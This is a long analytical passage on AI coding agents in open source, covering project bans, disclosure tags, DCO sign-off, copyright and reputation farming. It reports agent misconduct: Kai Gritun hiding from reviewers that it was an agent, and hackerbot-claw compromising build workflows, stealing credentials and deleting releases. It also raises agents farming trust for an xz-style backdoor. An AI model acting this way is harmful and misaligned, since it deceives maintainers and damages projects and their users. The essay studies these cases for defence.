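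The slogan works as an objection to rejecting agents' code without reading it only if maintainers want nothing from a contribution except good code, can judge the code's quality by reading it, and can do so without spending time or effort.

Projects often want more than good code. Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains Zig's ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* by comparing open source to poker. Cro argues that most of a contributor's value comes long after their first pull request, once they have become skilled and trusted, so reviewing that first request is a bet on the person: "you play the person, not the cards". The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) makes a similar point about reviewers, who put up with tedious work partly because they may be teaching a future maintainer, and who find it demoralising when their advice goes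 to a machine.

A project can gain more from reviewing a newcomer's first patch than from reviewing an agent's better one, because the newcomer may stay. Suppose each patch takes an hour to review, and the newcomer's saves the project half an hour while the agent's saves three hours. Counting only the code, the project loses half an hour on the newcomer's patch and gains two hours on the agent's. But if one newcomer in 20 stays and eventually saves the project a net 100 hours, that adds five hours per newcomer on average, so reviewing the newcomer's patch gains 4.5 hours. It remains the better choice as long as more than one newcomer in 40 stays.

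The contributor poker argument depends on how many contributors a project can expect to keep. *Note on Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Beckman, 2026) quotes Cro, who grants that someone who uses LLMs could be a good contributor but thinks it would be "irrational" for Zig to bet on them when it has a huge pool of other people to choose from. The maintainer of a small library who hears from three strangers a year has no such pool. If none of them ever stays, the maintainer might do better to take an agent's patch.

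Feedback to agents isn't always wasted, because an agent's operator can write the lesson into its instructions, much as Vercel refines its own agents' prompts. Godot is right that the model doesn't learn from a review as a person does. Maintainers also can't make a stranger update an agent's instructions, or check whether they have.

A project can also lose useful code because of a ban. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was written in Zig, and its developers maintain their own version of the language. Willison (2026) reports that they made Bun compile four times faster but didn't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A core Zig contributor replied that the project wouldn't have accepted this change anyway, so it is a weak example of a loss. Other examples are hard to find because people seldom announce patches they decide not to send.

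### What a reviewer can see in the code

Reviewers can't judge everything that matters about a submission from its code. A function that a model has reproduced from a program with an incompatible licence looks like any other function. The code also doesn't show whether its author will help when it breaks two years later. Even correctness is easy to misjudge. The developers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, complained of receiving AI-assisted code that looked very neat but "did nothing it said it did". Qi and colleagues found the same problem in merged changes meant to improve speed.

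Defenders of the slogan can answer that people copy code and disappear too. Relying on the sender's reputation can also go badly wrong for a maintainer. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that limits on outsiders would not have stopped two major attacks, the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, because both spread through releases from accounts people already trusted.

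A better remedy is to ask every contributor for evidence. The image-processing library Kornia requires local test output with any change to the software's behavior, and llama.cpp asks for a working demonstration with every security report. These rules treat people and agents alike and make bad work easier to detect. But a model can invent test output, someone has to run a demonstration to know that it works, and neither kind of evidence shows that the project needs the change.

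### Who pays for the judging

Judging code takes time, and the slogan's weakest assumption is that it doesn't. Maintainers who get more requests than they can review have to choose which to open, and some projects explicitly consider the sender's history. When a new contributor sends a request that is mostly AI-generated, with little human input, the maintainers of Mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors, close it. They could still review the same code from a longstanding contributor.

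This can be unfair to individuals. A careful operator whose agent has written an excellent fix may have it refused because other people's agents send bad ones. LLVM's rule still lets that operator contribute the fix easily, by reading it, making sure they understand it and submitting it themselves. Zig's rule bars the fix however careful the operator is.

The operator still has the right to use and publish their own version, as Bun does, but an open source licence doesn't entitle anyone to a maintainer's time. Kelley makes this point by comparing AI use to smoking, which he doesn't tell others to give up but won't allow "in my house". Maintaining a separate version is hard work, though, and most users will never hear of it, so the right may not be worth much for a small fix.

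A review can still take a lot of work when the reviewers know the sender. A member of Node.js's technical committee submitted a 19,000-line change written with Claude Code, and someone had to read all of it. More than 80 developers responded by signing a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. In the discussion *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, one participant used the term "AI taxation" for the effort of advising a model through its user.

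The slogan would be more convincing if AI reviewers could reliably sort good patches from bad ones in seconds, because a project would then have much less reason to refuse agents' work unread. But models that good could probably write the patches too. Ruiz asks why he should have someone else write the code "if writing code is now the easiest part of the process". A project that cares only about code might therefore refuse people's patches as well as agents' and write everything with its own tools. The best reason to keep accepting work from strangers is that some of them may bring something besides code, such as knowledge of how they use the software or years of future help.

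### The easy issue at matplotlib

Matplotlib keeps some easy issues for beginners, a practice that is hard to reconcile with the slogan. If the agent's patch had been perfect and had taken no effort to review, the slogan would imply that the maintainers should have merged it. But merging it would have closed a practice issue without any beginner learning from it.

LLVM also forbids AI on issues labelled "good first issue", even for experienced contributors. Its policy describes these tasks as "generally not urgent" and says that automating the fix "squanders the learning opportunity".

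The best reply on the agent's behalf is that software exists for its users. Millions of people draw charts, and it seems odd to leave their software slower than it could be so that one person can practise. Beginners could also practise on problems that somebody has already solved. This reply would be decisive if the issue had been a security hole, because no maintainer should leave one open for beginners to practise on.

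The reply is weak in this case, because the promised gain was tiny and the maintainers later rejected the change on its merits. Beginners also get less from practising on a solved issue than from fixing an open one. A beginner whose fix goes into matplotlib has learnt how the project works and has a reason to come back. The maintainers were therefore right to turn the agent away from this issue, whatever the quality of its patch. That doesn't justify refusing agents on every other issue. If a tedious bug has sat unclaimed for three years, refusing an agent doesn't save a learning opportunity for a beginner, and the decision should depend on how much work the review would take and whether anyone will maintain the fix.

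### Newcomers who are shut out

Rules against agents also affect people, and rules that don't mention AI can affect them most. A project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators refuses a student's first hand-written fix along with the slop. It can't defend this on the grounds that it wants to train future maintainers, because it has closed off the usual way for them to start. Ruiz and Schott can argue, though, that they have little time and no duty to teach. Their projects still accept bug reports and discussion, and Schott says Flue is trying to work out how to help people progress from there.

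Godot still lets people with three or fewer merged pull requests send bug fixes and documentation, but they need permission before they propose a new feature or a major restructuring. This rule delays talented newcomers with big ideas, but it steers beginners towards small changes that reviewers can check quickly and use to teach them. webpack likewise advises beginners to start with changes they fully understand, and warns that passing a maintainer's comments to an LLM "doesn't help anyone grow".

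Language rules can exclude people by accident. Zig forbids translation by LLMs and invites people to post in their own language, leaving readers to translate. The invitation is generous in principle, but someone who writes in Vietnamese may reasonably doubt that anyone will bother to translate their post. Godot accepts machine translation if a person wrote the original, which protects human conversation just as well and excludes fewer people.

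Newcomers are also the most vulnerable when a maintainer wrongly decides that a request "looks AI", since they have no earlier work to point to.

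## Disclosure and attribution

Disclosure means telling the recipient that AI helped with a submission, and how, so that maintainers don't have to guess whether a request "looks AI". Attribution means recording who or what gets credit for the work and who vouches for it. Detection means working out from the submission itself that someone used AI, whatever the contributor said about it.

A project can have disclosure, attribution or detection without the other two. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to name an AI as co-author or credit it in the commit, according to an LWN report quoted in a message on the Linux kernel's mailing list. The kernel once had attribution without disclosure. Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer who works at Nvidia, submitted a patch for version 6.15 under his own name without mentioning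 that a model had written all of it, including the description. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI generated code* reports that the patch worked but slowed the software down, and that reviewers and testers missed the slowdown. The maintainers who labelled requests as slop could often rely only on detection.

### Where the information goes

The simplest place to disclose is the pull request. The company Mozilla.ai has a form for its library any-llm with three options: no AI, AI for drafting or refactoring, and fully AI-generated. The company also asks contributors which model and tool they used. *AI Generated Code Isn’t Cheating* (2026), on the company's blog, explains that the answers let reviewers be frank. A reviewer who only suspects AI may hold back for fear of insulting someone who wrote the code by hand.

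A labelled account such as Devin's discloses AI use, though many agents post from their users' own accounts. Lines at the end of a commit message can also disclose AI use, and git stores them with the code in the project's history.

| Line | Whom or what it names | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authored-by | A second author | Shared credit for the commit |
| Assisted-by | A tool | The tool helped but is not an author |
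| Signed-off-by | A person | The person certifies that they may contribute the code |

Someone who reads the code in ten years may never see the old pull request, but will easily find a line in the commit message that discloses the use of AI. Projects don't all interpret these lines the same way. Claude Code by default names Claude in a Co-authored-by line, but under the OpenInfra Foundation's policy, that line means that a human contributor takes responsibility for the whole commit, which Claude can't do. OpenInfra recommends Assisted-by instead, and still accepts an older line, Generated-by.

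Defaults like Claude Code's have a large effect on who discloses. Users who never open the settings disclose automatically, and anyone who finds the disclosure line untidy can turn it off. A missing line may therefore reflect a tool's settings rather than a decision to hide anything. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), who develops tools for kernel contributors, found it "pretty easy" to teach an agent to add a more useful line, saying that the model had helped with design, code and tests.

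### The Developer Certificate of Origin

On the Linux kernel and many other projects, a Signed-off-by line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about where the code came from. Kernel developers introduced it in 2004, when the company SCO was claiming that Linux contained its code. The signer certifies at least one of the first three clauses, and always the fourth:

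- (a) The signer created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, has a suitable open source licence, and that licence allows the signer to submit it.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the contribution directly to the signer, who has not changed it.
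- (d) The signer understands that the contribution is public, and that the project may keep and redistribute a record of it indefinitely, including the signer's personal details.

An agent can't certify a patch under the Developer Certificate of Origin, even if it adds a Signed-off-by line. It holds no rights in the code, can't enter into an agreement, and can't answer in court if the certification is false. Clause (c) lets a contributor pass on a patch that another person has certified, but an agent isn't a person, so the contributor can't rely on its sign-off.

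The human who signs for an agent's patch has to rely mainly on clause (a). That clause fits someone who directed a model and edited the result, but it fits badly if the person only typed one sentence, because it is then unclear what the signer created. Clause (a) also lacks the words "to the best of my knowledge", though nobody can compare a model's output with everything in its training data. Some tools flag output that resembles published code, and OpenInfra tells contributors to use this feature, but it can't catch every copy. Projects that accept fully generated patches with a sign-off are in effect reading clause (a) generously.

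The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An assistant that looks for bugs must also try to build a demonstration of any non-trivial bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise it must write and test a fix, report whatever it couldn't verify, and leave the result for a person to review, since it "must never send anything itself". An agent working as MJ Rathbun did would break these rules even if its patches were good.

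### Code with no human author

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose only listed author was a machine. When a work mixes human and AI material, copyright can still protect the human part. The Office tells applicants to claim only what they wrote themselves, or their creative arrangement of the human and AI material, according to guidance quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026).

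A project can use AI-written code even if nobody holds the copyright, since OpenInfra points out that public domain material is compatible with every open source licence. But the project may have trouble enforcing its licence on that code. Linux, for example, uses the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. That requirement depends on copyright, so it may not bind a company that takes only the AI-written code.

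LPAR, a personal blog, argues that the GPL will be unenforceable on any part of Linux if nobody can tell which parts came from AI. That goes too far, because people wrote the kernel by hand for three decades, and a company that wanted a closed version of Linux would still need most of that code. The argument is stronger for a new project that agents wrote almost entirely, or for a single AI-written driver that someone copies out of the kernel.

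Projects also worry that the code might belong to someone else. If a tool's output includes another party's code, the Linux Foundation expects the contributor to confirm that they have permission to use it, and to pass on the owner's notice and licence terms. A contributor who doesn't recognise the copied code can't do either. Concern about ownership was one reason to record which model had helped with each patch. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, recalled that developers could use this record to find the commits a model might have tainted if a court ruled against it, or if it tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet wouldn't guess whether either use would prove worthwhile.

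### The rise and fall of a kernel tag

Under the kernel's first rules for coding assistants, published with version 7.0, contributors were supposed to add an Assisted-by line naming the agent and model version. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (1 July 2026), Christian Brauner proposed replacing these names with "LLM" because they gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Corbet accepted the patch. The change defeated both purposes Corbet had recalled, since developers can't search for one model's commits if the line is the same for every model.

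The line wasn't reliable anyway. The kernel's guide to submitting patches warned that leaving it out might impede acceptance, but Corbet said in the discussion of Brauner's patch that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before applying patches. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), about 10% of the changes in the run-up to version 7.3 (1,884 of 18,533) had the line. The graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models. His figure is for contributors rather than patches, but even if it is far too high, a reviewer could conclude very little from a missing line.

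Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. On 8 October, about 30 kernel developers at the invitation-only Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the requirement. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and worried that a compulsory line might scare them away from the tools. Levin, whose own undisclosed patch had helped start the debate, posted the change to the documentation the next day. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another leading maintainer, had written earlier that the line was already useful for many patches he handled, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he now supported removing it.

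Maintainers still want to know how people made their patches. Participants at the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and the kernel's separate document on generated content still called for disclosure when the discussion took place. The kernel's policy has therefore moved close to the Kubernetes rule, under which contributors disclose AI use to reviewers but don't credit AI in the code's history. A cover letter can explain how someone used a model much better than a tag can, but it is harder to search. Contributors who want to hide AI use can leave it out of a cover letter as easily as they can omit a tag.

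### How often people disclose

Hora and Robbes found that 60 of 118 open source projects' AI policies required disclosure of AI use, though one of their examples, the policy of the desktop application toolkit Electron, only encourages it. Four policies explicitly didn't require disclosure. The database project ClickHouse calls AI a normal tool, "similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard".

Raskin and colleagues found that 14% of requests flagged as slop disclosed AI use at the outset, and another 1.6% did so only after a maintainer asked. These figures don't apply to contributors in general, because the sample includes only requests that maintainers disliked, and not every project in it required disclosure. Some of the senders may not have used AI at all.

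Developers describe themselves as much more open. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025) surveyed 111 developers for *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*. Of these, 76.6% said they always or sometimes declare AI-generated code, and 23.4% said they never do. The first group includes developers who declare it only occasionally, and people who agree to answer questions about declaring AI may be more conscientious about it than most.

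Kashif and colleagues also collected 613 code files from 586 GitHub repositories in which a comment declared AI help. Some comments just named the tool, while others included the whole prompt. These files can't show how common disclosure is, because the researchers found them by searching for declarations. In the survey, developers said they declared AI code to track it for later review and debugging, or because they thought declaring it was ethical. Those who didn't declare it had often rewritten the code heavily, or thought that asking a model was no different from looking something up in a forum. The researchers searched for code from tools like Copilot and ChatGPT, mostly before agents were common, so the study can't show what people do when an agent writes the whole patch.

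### Whether disclosure changes the verdict

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which found no penalty for disclosing AI use. In it, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the author was described as junior or senior and whether the commit message disclosed AI use. Disclosure lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, which is well within chance. A senior title raised them by 0.18.

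Nearly all of these reviewers (97.8%) generated code with AI themselves, and they work for a company that sells AI coding tools. Some may also have missed the note. Written feedback mentioned AI in only 28 of the 238 reviews where the note said the author had used it, and in 7 of the 236 where it said the author hadn't. The engineers rated the code and its author but did not decide whether to merge anything.

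Butler and colleagues summarise earlier studies that did find a penalty. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI and was close to zero among those who had. Schilke and Reimann found in thirteen experiments that people trusted others less after they disclosed AI use, even when the AI had only proofread. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labelled as machine-written. That study predates large language models, and its label described a machine working with no human author, which is closer to an unsupervised agent than to a programmer with an assistant.

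*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated tests, without asking for more explanation. They were less willing when AI had written the change, for all eight types of change in the survey. The drop was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The survey probably overstates the effect, because the AI question always came second and mentioned explanation by a human. Reviewers who want an explanation may also still accept the change once they get one.

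These results are compatible if the penalty for disclosure depends mostly on the reviewer. The penalty seems to be small where everyone uses AI. Volunteers who have spent a year closing low-quality AI contributions are probably more bothered by disclosed AI use than Microsoft's engineers are, though none of these experiments tested them.

### Why honest contributors can lose

Contributors who disclose AI use to a project that bans it can have their work rejected. De Icaza tried to contribute a small bug fix to Godot that his team had already used in production. He says that he disclosed his AI workflow and that the project rejected the fix because of its rules. The fix was a trial for some 60 to 80 improvements, which his team can keep in its own version of Godot. He argues that such rules penalise transparency, because they stop people who disclose their tools and encourage others to pretend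 they typed everything.

A made-up example shows when contributors have an incentive to hide AI use. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of acceptance if the maintainer believes a person wrote it, and 50% if the contributor discloses AI use. If maintainers detect hidden AI use with probability d and reject the patch whenever they do, a contributor who hides it has a 60% × (1 − d) chance of acceptance. Hiding it therefore gives the better chance unless maintainers catch more than one case in six. Under a total ban, a disclosed patch has no chance, so contributors do better by hiding AI use at any detection rate below 100%, unless they have something else to lose. A programmer with ten years of work in the project has much more to lose than someone with a week-old account.

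Once some contributors start hiding their AI use, those who still disclose it are probably more careful than average. A maintainer who reviews disclosed patches more strictly is then strictest with the contributors who least need it, and they may stop disclosing as a result. Something similar happened with curl's form for declaring AI use, which received three or four honest answers and then none.

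Projects can promise not to hold disclosure against anyone. OpenInfra calls its label "context" and says it is not grounds for rejection, and the policy of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, states that there is "no penalty for using AI tools". These promises help against prejudice, but they can't remove every disadvantage of disclosing. If reviewers check disclosed patches more carefully, the contributor waits longer and answers more questions. Without that extra checking, projects have less reason to ask for disclosure.

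Asking everyone for the same evidence, as Kornia does with test output, makes hiding AI use less advantageous, because people who hide it still have to provide the evidence. Torvalds took a similar view when the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued for keeping clear expectations about AI use. He sarcastically told Pinchart to stop using compilers and write his patches in assembler. His point was that contributors should understand their code, whatever tools they use. But that standard doesn't help reviewers decide which patches to read first, which is one thing they wanted from disclosure.

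At the summit, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time on. The tag would probably fail even faster than Assisted-by, because if it got contributors more of a maintainer's time, people who had used AI would have a good reason to add it.

### How much help counts

Hora and Robbes found that many policies use vague thresholds for disclosure, such as "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" AI use. Ghostty, a terminal program, avoids this by requiring people to disclose AI use "in any form". That rule is clear, but it applies equally to a corrected comma and a generated patch. A better test is whether knowing about the AI use would change what a sensible reviewer checks.

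By that test, a contributor who uses AI only to polish the English of a pull request has nothing important to disclose, since the code is the same, as long as they reread the result. Mozilla.ai accepts help with grammar, but typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, allows AI in code and requires people to write the description themselves. Contributors whose first language isn't English are in an awkward position, because polished AI prose makes maintainers suspicious, yet the experiments by Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosing AI proofreading also reduces trust. De Icaza, who is Mexican, discloses in his blog post that he had an AI tool fix the writing. Adding a sentence to a pull request to explain that AI edited the text and not the code takes little effort and might prevent a false accusation.

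Disclosure is harder to judge when a handwritten patch contains one generated function. Suppose a model wrote 12 lines of a 300-line patch, and those lines stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Few people would call 4% of a patch substantial, but a mistake in those lines could corrupt a user's files. A reviewer would want to know, so the contributor should say which function the model wrote. One kernel developer suggested recording the purpose of AI help next to the tag, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner, replying to that developer, preferred to let each part of the kernel set its own rules.

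AI review makes the boundary even less clear. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel now has a bot called Sashiko that reviews patches. If someone writes a patch by hand and then corrects a mistake that Sashiko found, AI has improved the code, and one kernel developer asked whether the tag should cover this too. Reviewers can already see what the project's own bot said, so a separate disclosure would add nothing.

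When a person rewrites an agent's patch, OpenInfra suggests considering whether to remove the AI label before the final commit. That makes sense if the label is there to warn reviewers, since they will be reading a person's code. But OpenInfra also wants the label so that people can later trace where the work came from, and rewriting doesn't always change that. If the model copied its design closely from a program with an incompatible licence, a person who renamed the variables and tidied the loops might still be submitting a copy. The label should stay unless the person has replaced the substance of the code. If they kept only the idea of what to fix, the patch is theirs, and a sentence in the pull request is enough to disclose the agent's role.

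### A contributor wrongly accused

Disclosure can't help someone who used no AI, because they have nothing to disclose and can't prove they didn't use it. The maintainer usually can't prove that someone did use it, either. In the kernel discussion, Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes Vlastimil Babka as saying that a patch may show many signs of a language model and its sender can still deny it, since "there is no definite proof".

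How often an accusation is wrong depends on the maintainer's judgement and on the share of patches that come from AI. Suppose a maintainer recognises 90% of AI-written patches but mistakes 10% of handwritten ones for AI. The table shows the results for 100 patches.

| AI-written patches | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
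| 40 | 36 | 6 | 14% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

A ban that discourages AI patches would move a project towards the bottom row. Its maintainers would make fewer accusations, but a larger share of them would be against people who had obeyed the rule.

Real error rates are unknown. Few senders in the slop study protested, and only some of those denied using AI, while others asked for another chance or lashed out. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may confuse AI work with beginners' work, and some of the signs that bots check for fit both. A bot at Hugging Face's transformers library flags new GitHub accounts and accounts that have copied unusually many repositories within a day. An eager student on the first day of a programming course could match both descriptions.

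Several projects let contributors suspected of submitting AI-written code respond without proving who wrote it. A bot at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks senders to include a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested the change. Electron's bot invites people to resubmit if it closed their pull request by mistake. Asking for evidence that a change works is fairer than asking someone to admit using AI, because an honest contributor can provide it, and the evidence is useful to the maintainer even if the suspicion was correct.

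Maintainers can often avoid accusing someone of submitting AI-written code. If a patch doesn't fix the bug, duplicates another request or has no tests, they can close it for that reason, which the sender can check and perhaps correct. If the patch is good and the project accepts AI help, they have no reason to make the accusation. Maintainers of a project that bans AI help still have to consider who wrote the code.

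## Reputation and identity when contributing can be automated

A regular contributor to open source has a public record of merged pull requests, reviews and comments, which GitHub shows on their profile. Maintainers use it to decide whose pull requests to read first and, eventually, who should get merge access. Before agents, a long record was fairly good evidence that the contributor had put in sustained effort, could program well, and was a real person the project could reach when something broke.

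### What an agent's record shows

Agents have weakened contributions most as evidence of effort. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, explains that people once had to learn DataFusion, the Rust language and the project's procedures before they could contribute. He therefore took a pull request as a sign of commitment and felt he owed its author a review. Between June and October 2026, the number of accounts sending DataFusion their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests there in under three hours, and some accounts sent over 500, which once would have taken years of spare time but may now require only leaving an agent running.

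GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that the effort contributing used to require never guaranteed quality and also kept people out.

An agent's record is still some evidence of skill if reviewers read its fixes before merging them. But that skill comes from the combination of model, harness and instructions, and the operator can change any of these at any time without changing the account's name. MJ Rathbun's operator repeatedly switched the agent between models from different companies. Vercel can rely on its own agents' records because its engineers know when they have changed a prompt.

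An account's contribution record is weakest as evidence that a person is behind the account. An agent may answer comments for as long as its operator pays for it, while the operator remains unreachable, as happened at matplotlib.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI.

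| Respondents who said they | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Consider how well the author (or prompter) knows that part of the code | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Consider the size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Block approval if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Of the reviewers surveyed, 77.9% said that the author's track record affected their trust in human work. For AI work, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the model, and only 32.3% the reputation of the tool, so many reviewers seem to judge the person using the agent rather than the agent itself. The questionnaire didn't offer an agent's own track record as an answer, so it can't show whether reviewers would trust an agent more after a few hundred merged requests. It also measures what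 reviewers say they do, which may differ from what they do with a real request.

### Kai Gritun's two weeks

On 1 February 2026, someone created a GitHub account for an AI agent called "Kai Gritun". Within two weeks, the agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Projects that merged its changes included the development tool Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of automatic code checks. Neither its GitHub profile nor its commercial website identified it as an agent.

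Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket, learned about the agent when it emailed him. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the agent called itself autonomous, cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues. The agent also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw. Apostol describes its emails to maintainers as pitches for paid consulting.

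None of this was an attack. The merged fixes had passed human review, and Socket granted that "open source got improvements". Freelancers have long used open source work to advertise themselves. The agent told Lawson it was an AI agent but didn't tell the maintainers reviewing its code, an omission that would break many projects' disclosure rules. Apostol writes that all this happened without human intervention, but the public activity would look the same if an operator had chosen the projects and written the sales pitch.

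Socket was warning about what someone else could do in the same way, and considered it "almost beside the point" whether Kai Gritun itself had malicious instructions. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in xz, software that Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* describes as present on nearly all versions of Linux. A contributor called Jia Tan had spent years earning the project's trust before adding the backdoor. Socket inferred that an agent could build such a reputation much faster.

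That inference goes well beyond the case. Kai Gritun sent barely more than one request per project, and one or two merged fixes don't give anyone the power to publish a release. Jia Tan earned that power by contributing to xz for years, and an agent can't shorten that time. Agents are more likely to help an attacker keep up the work across many projects. One operator could have agents contribute helpfully to 50 small projects for two years and wait for a tired maintainer to offer one of them a share of the job. Kai Gritun's two weeks of activity are no evidence that anyone is doing this, and Socket sells protection against such attacks. But trying it clearly takes less effort than it used to.

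### Reputation farming

Socket called Kai Gritun's activity reputation farming. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) defines the term as artificially inflating one's standing in a community by manipulating interactions and contributions.

Reputation farming is older than the current agents. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warned that suspicious accounts were commenting on and approving pull requests that had been closed or merged more than a year before, so that their profiles showed approvals of merged work at well-known projects. OpenSSF had not seen reputation farming lead directly to an attack. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Solar Designer, 2024) relays an account of another method, in which someone opened a GitHub pull request containing changes that another developer had emailed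 to Linus Torvalds about two hours earlier. When Torvalds accepted the emailed version, GitHub marked the copy as merged, although Linux never merges anything through GitHub.

Kai Gritun is a borderline case by Gooding's definition because the account's merged fixes were genuine, while the accounts in the 2024 warning had done no useful work. A maintainer who calls that farming has to object either to the motive, which is hard to establish, or to the false impression that a person wrote the code.

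### An attacker with no reputation

Some attackers don't need a reputation. Orca Security reports that the GitHub account hackerbot-claw was created on 20 February 2026. Between 21 and 28 February, the account attacked the automated build systems of seven repositories and broke into five, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). The attacker stole credentials that allowed changes to projects' code and deleted 178 releases of the security tool Trivy. At one project, a Claude model reviewing the code detected the attack and warned against merging the change. GitHub has since removed the account.

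The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* links it to a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier, though the evidence is mixed. If the link is real, the earlier attempt was probably a rehearsal, and a person may have planned more of the campaign than "autonomous" suggests.

Hackerbot-claw didn't need maintainers to trust it, because the build systems acted on its submissions before anyone had accepted them. Checking a sender's reputation during review is too late to prevent that, so projects have to restrict what their build systems will do with submissions from strangers. Datadog, one of the targets, had emergency fixes in place within nine hours. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that the company receives nearly 10,000 internal and external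 pull requests a week, so its staff could hardly vet every sender personally.

### Vouching

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, announced Vouch in February 2026. A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of trusted usernames. Collaborators can add someone by commenting "vouch" on an issue, or block them with "denounce". The software can automatically close pull requests from people who aren't on the list. Projects can also read one another's lists, so a contributor whom one project trusts can start work at another straight away. Each project decides whom to trust, and Willison (2026) quotes Hashimoto as saying that he was "not the value police for the world". Hashimoto calls the system experimental in its public description, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026).

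Vouch works well against a high volume of contributions. It could have closed Kai Gritun's request at any project that required a vouch, even if the request had come from a new account. A project can instead block only denounced users, but then people can come back under new names, as they did at curl.

The weak point is the decision to vouch, because collaborators will often base it on the same record that agents can now produce. Jia Tan would have had no trouble getting a vouch. Sharing lists also spreads each mistake to more projects. Suppose 50 projects each have an independent 2% chance of vouching for a particular untrustworthy account. If they keep separate lists, the account gets into one project on average. If they all accept one another's vouches, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes the mistake and lets the account into all 50, for an average of 32 projects.

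rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, describes a website that collects these lists and gives every user a score, with more weight for vouches from popular repositories. The next step is to let projects approve contributors automatically by score. A high score would then be well worth farming, and a project could admit people whom none of its members had ever dealt with.

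Vouching is also hard on a student who knows nobody at the project and needs a sponsor before sending a first fix.

### Account age, known operators and signatures

An account-age rule is much simpler to run. Since 28 October 2026, projects that use GitHub's cap on open requests have been able to exempt accounts above a chosen age, or people with enough merged requests in that repository, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. An age rule slows down operators in a hurry, but also honest beginners. A patient operator can register accounts now and use them next year, and a thief can take over old ones. *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Compromises Nearly 5,000 Accounts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single campaign that gave attackers thousands of accounts, many of which presumably had years of honest history.

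If every agent account were tied to a known operator, maintainers would have a person they could find again, which the surveyed reviewers seemed to want. GitHub's terms already make the owner of a machine account responsible for it. But someone has to declare that the account belongs to an agent, and an operator who wants to hide this can use an ordinary account.

A project can try to check that a person is present. AutoGPT, which builds AI agents, asks contributors to sign a licence agreement on a separate website. Agents are bad at this today, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, partly because most operators don't want to give them a browser logged in to GitHub. This check is weak because an operator can sign by hand and leave the agent to do everything else. Asking for identity documents would be stricter, but would also exclude people with good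 reasons to contribute under a pseudonym.

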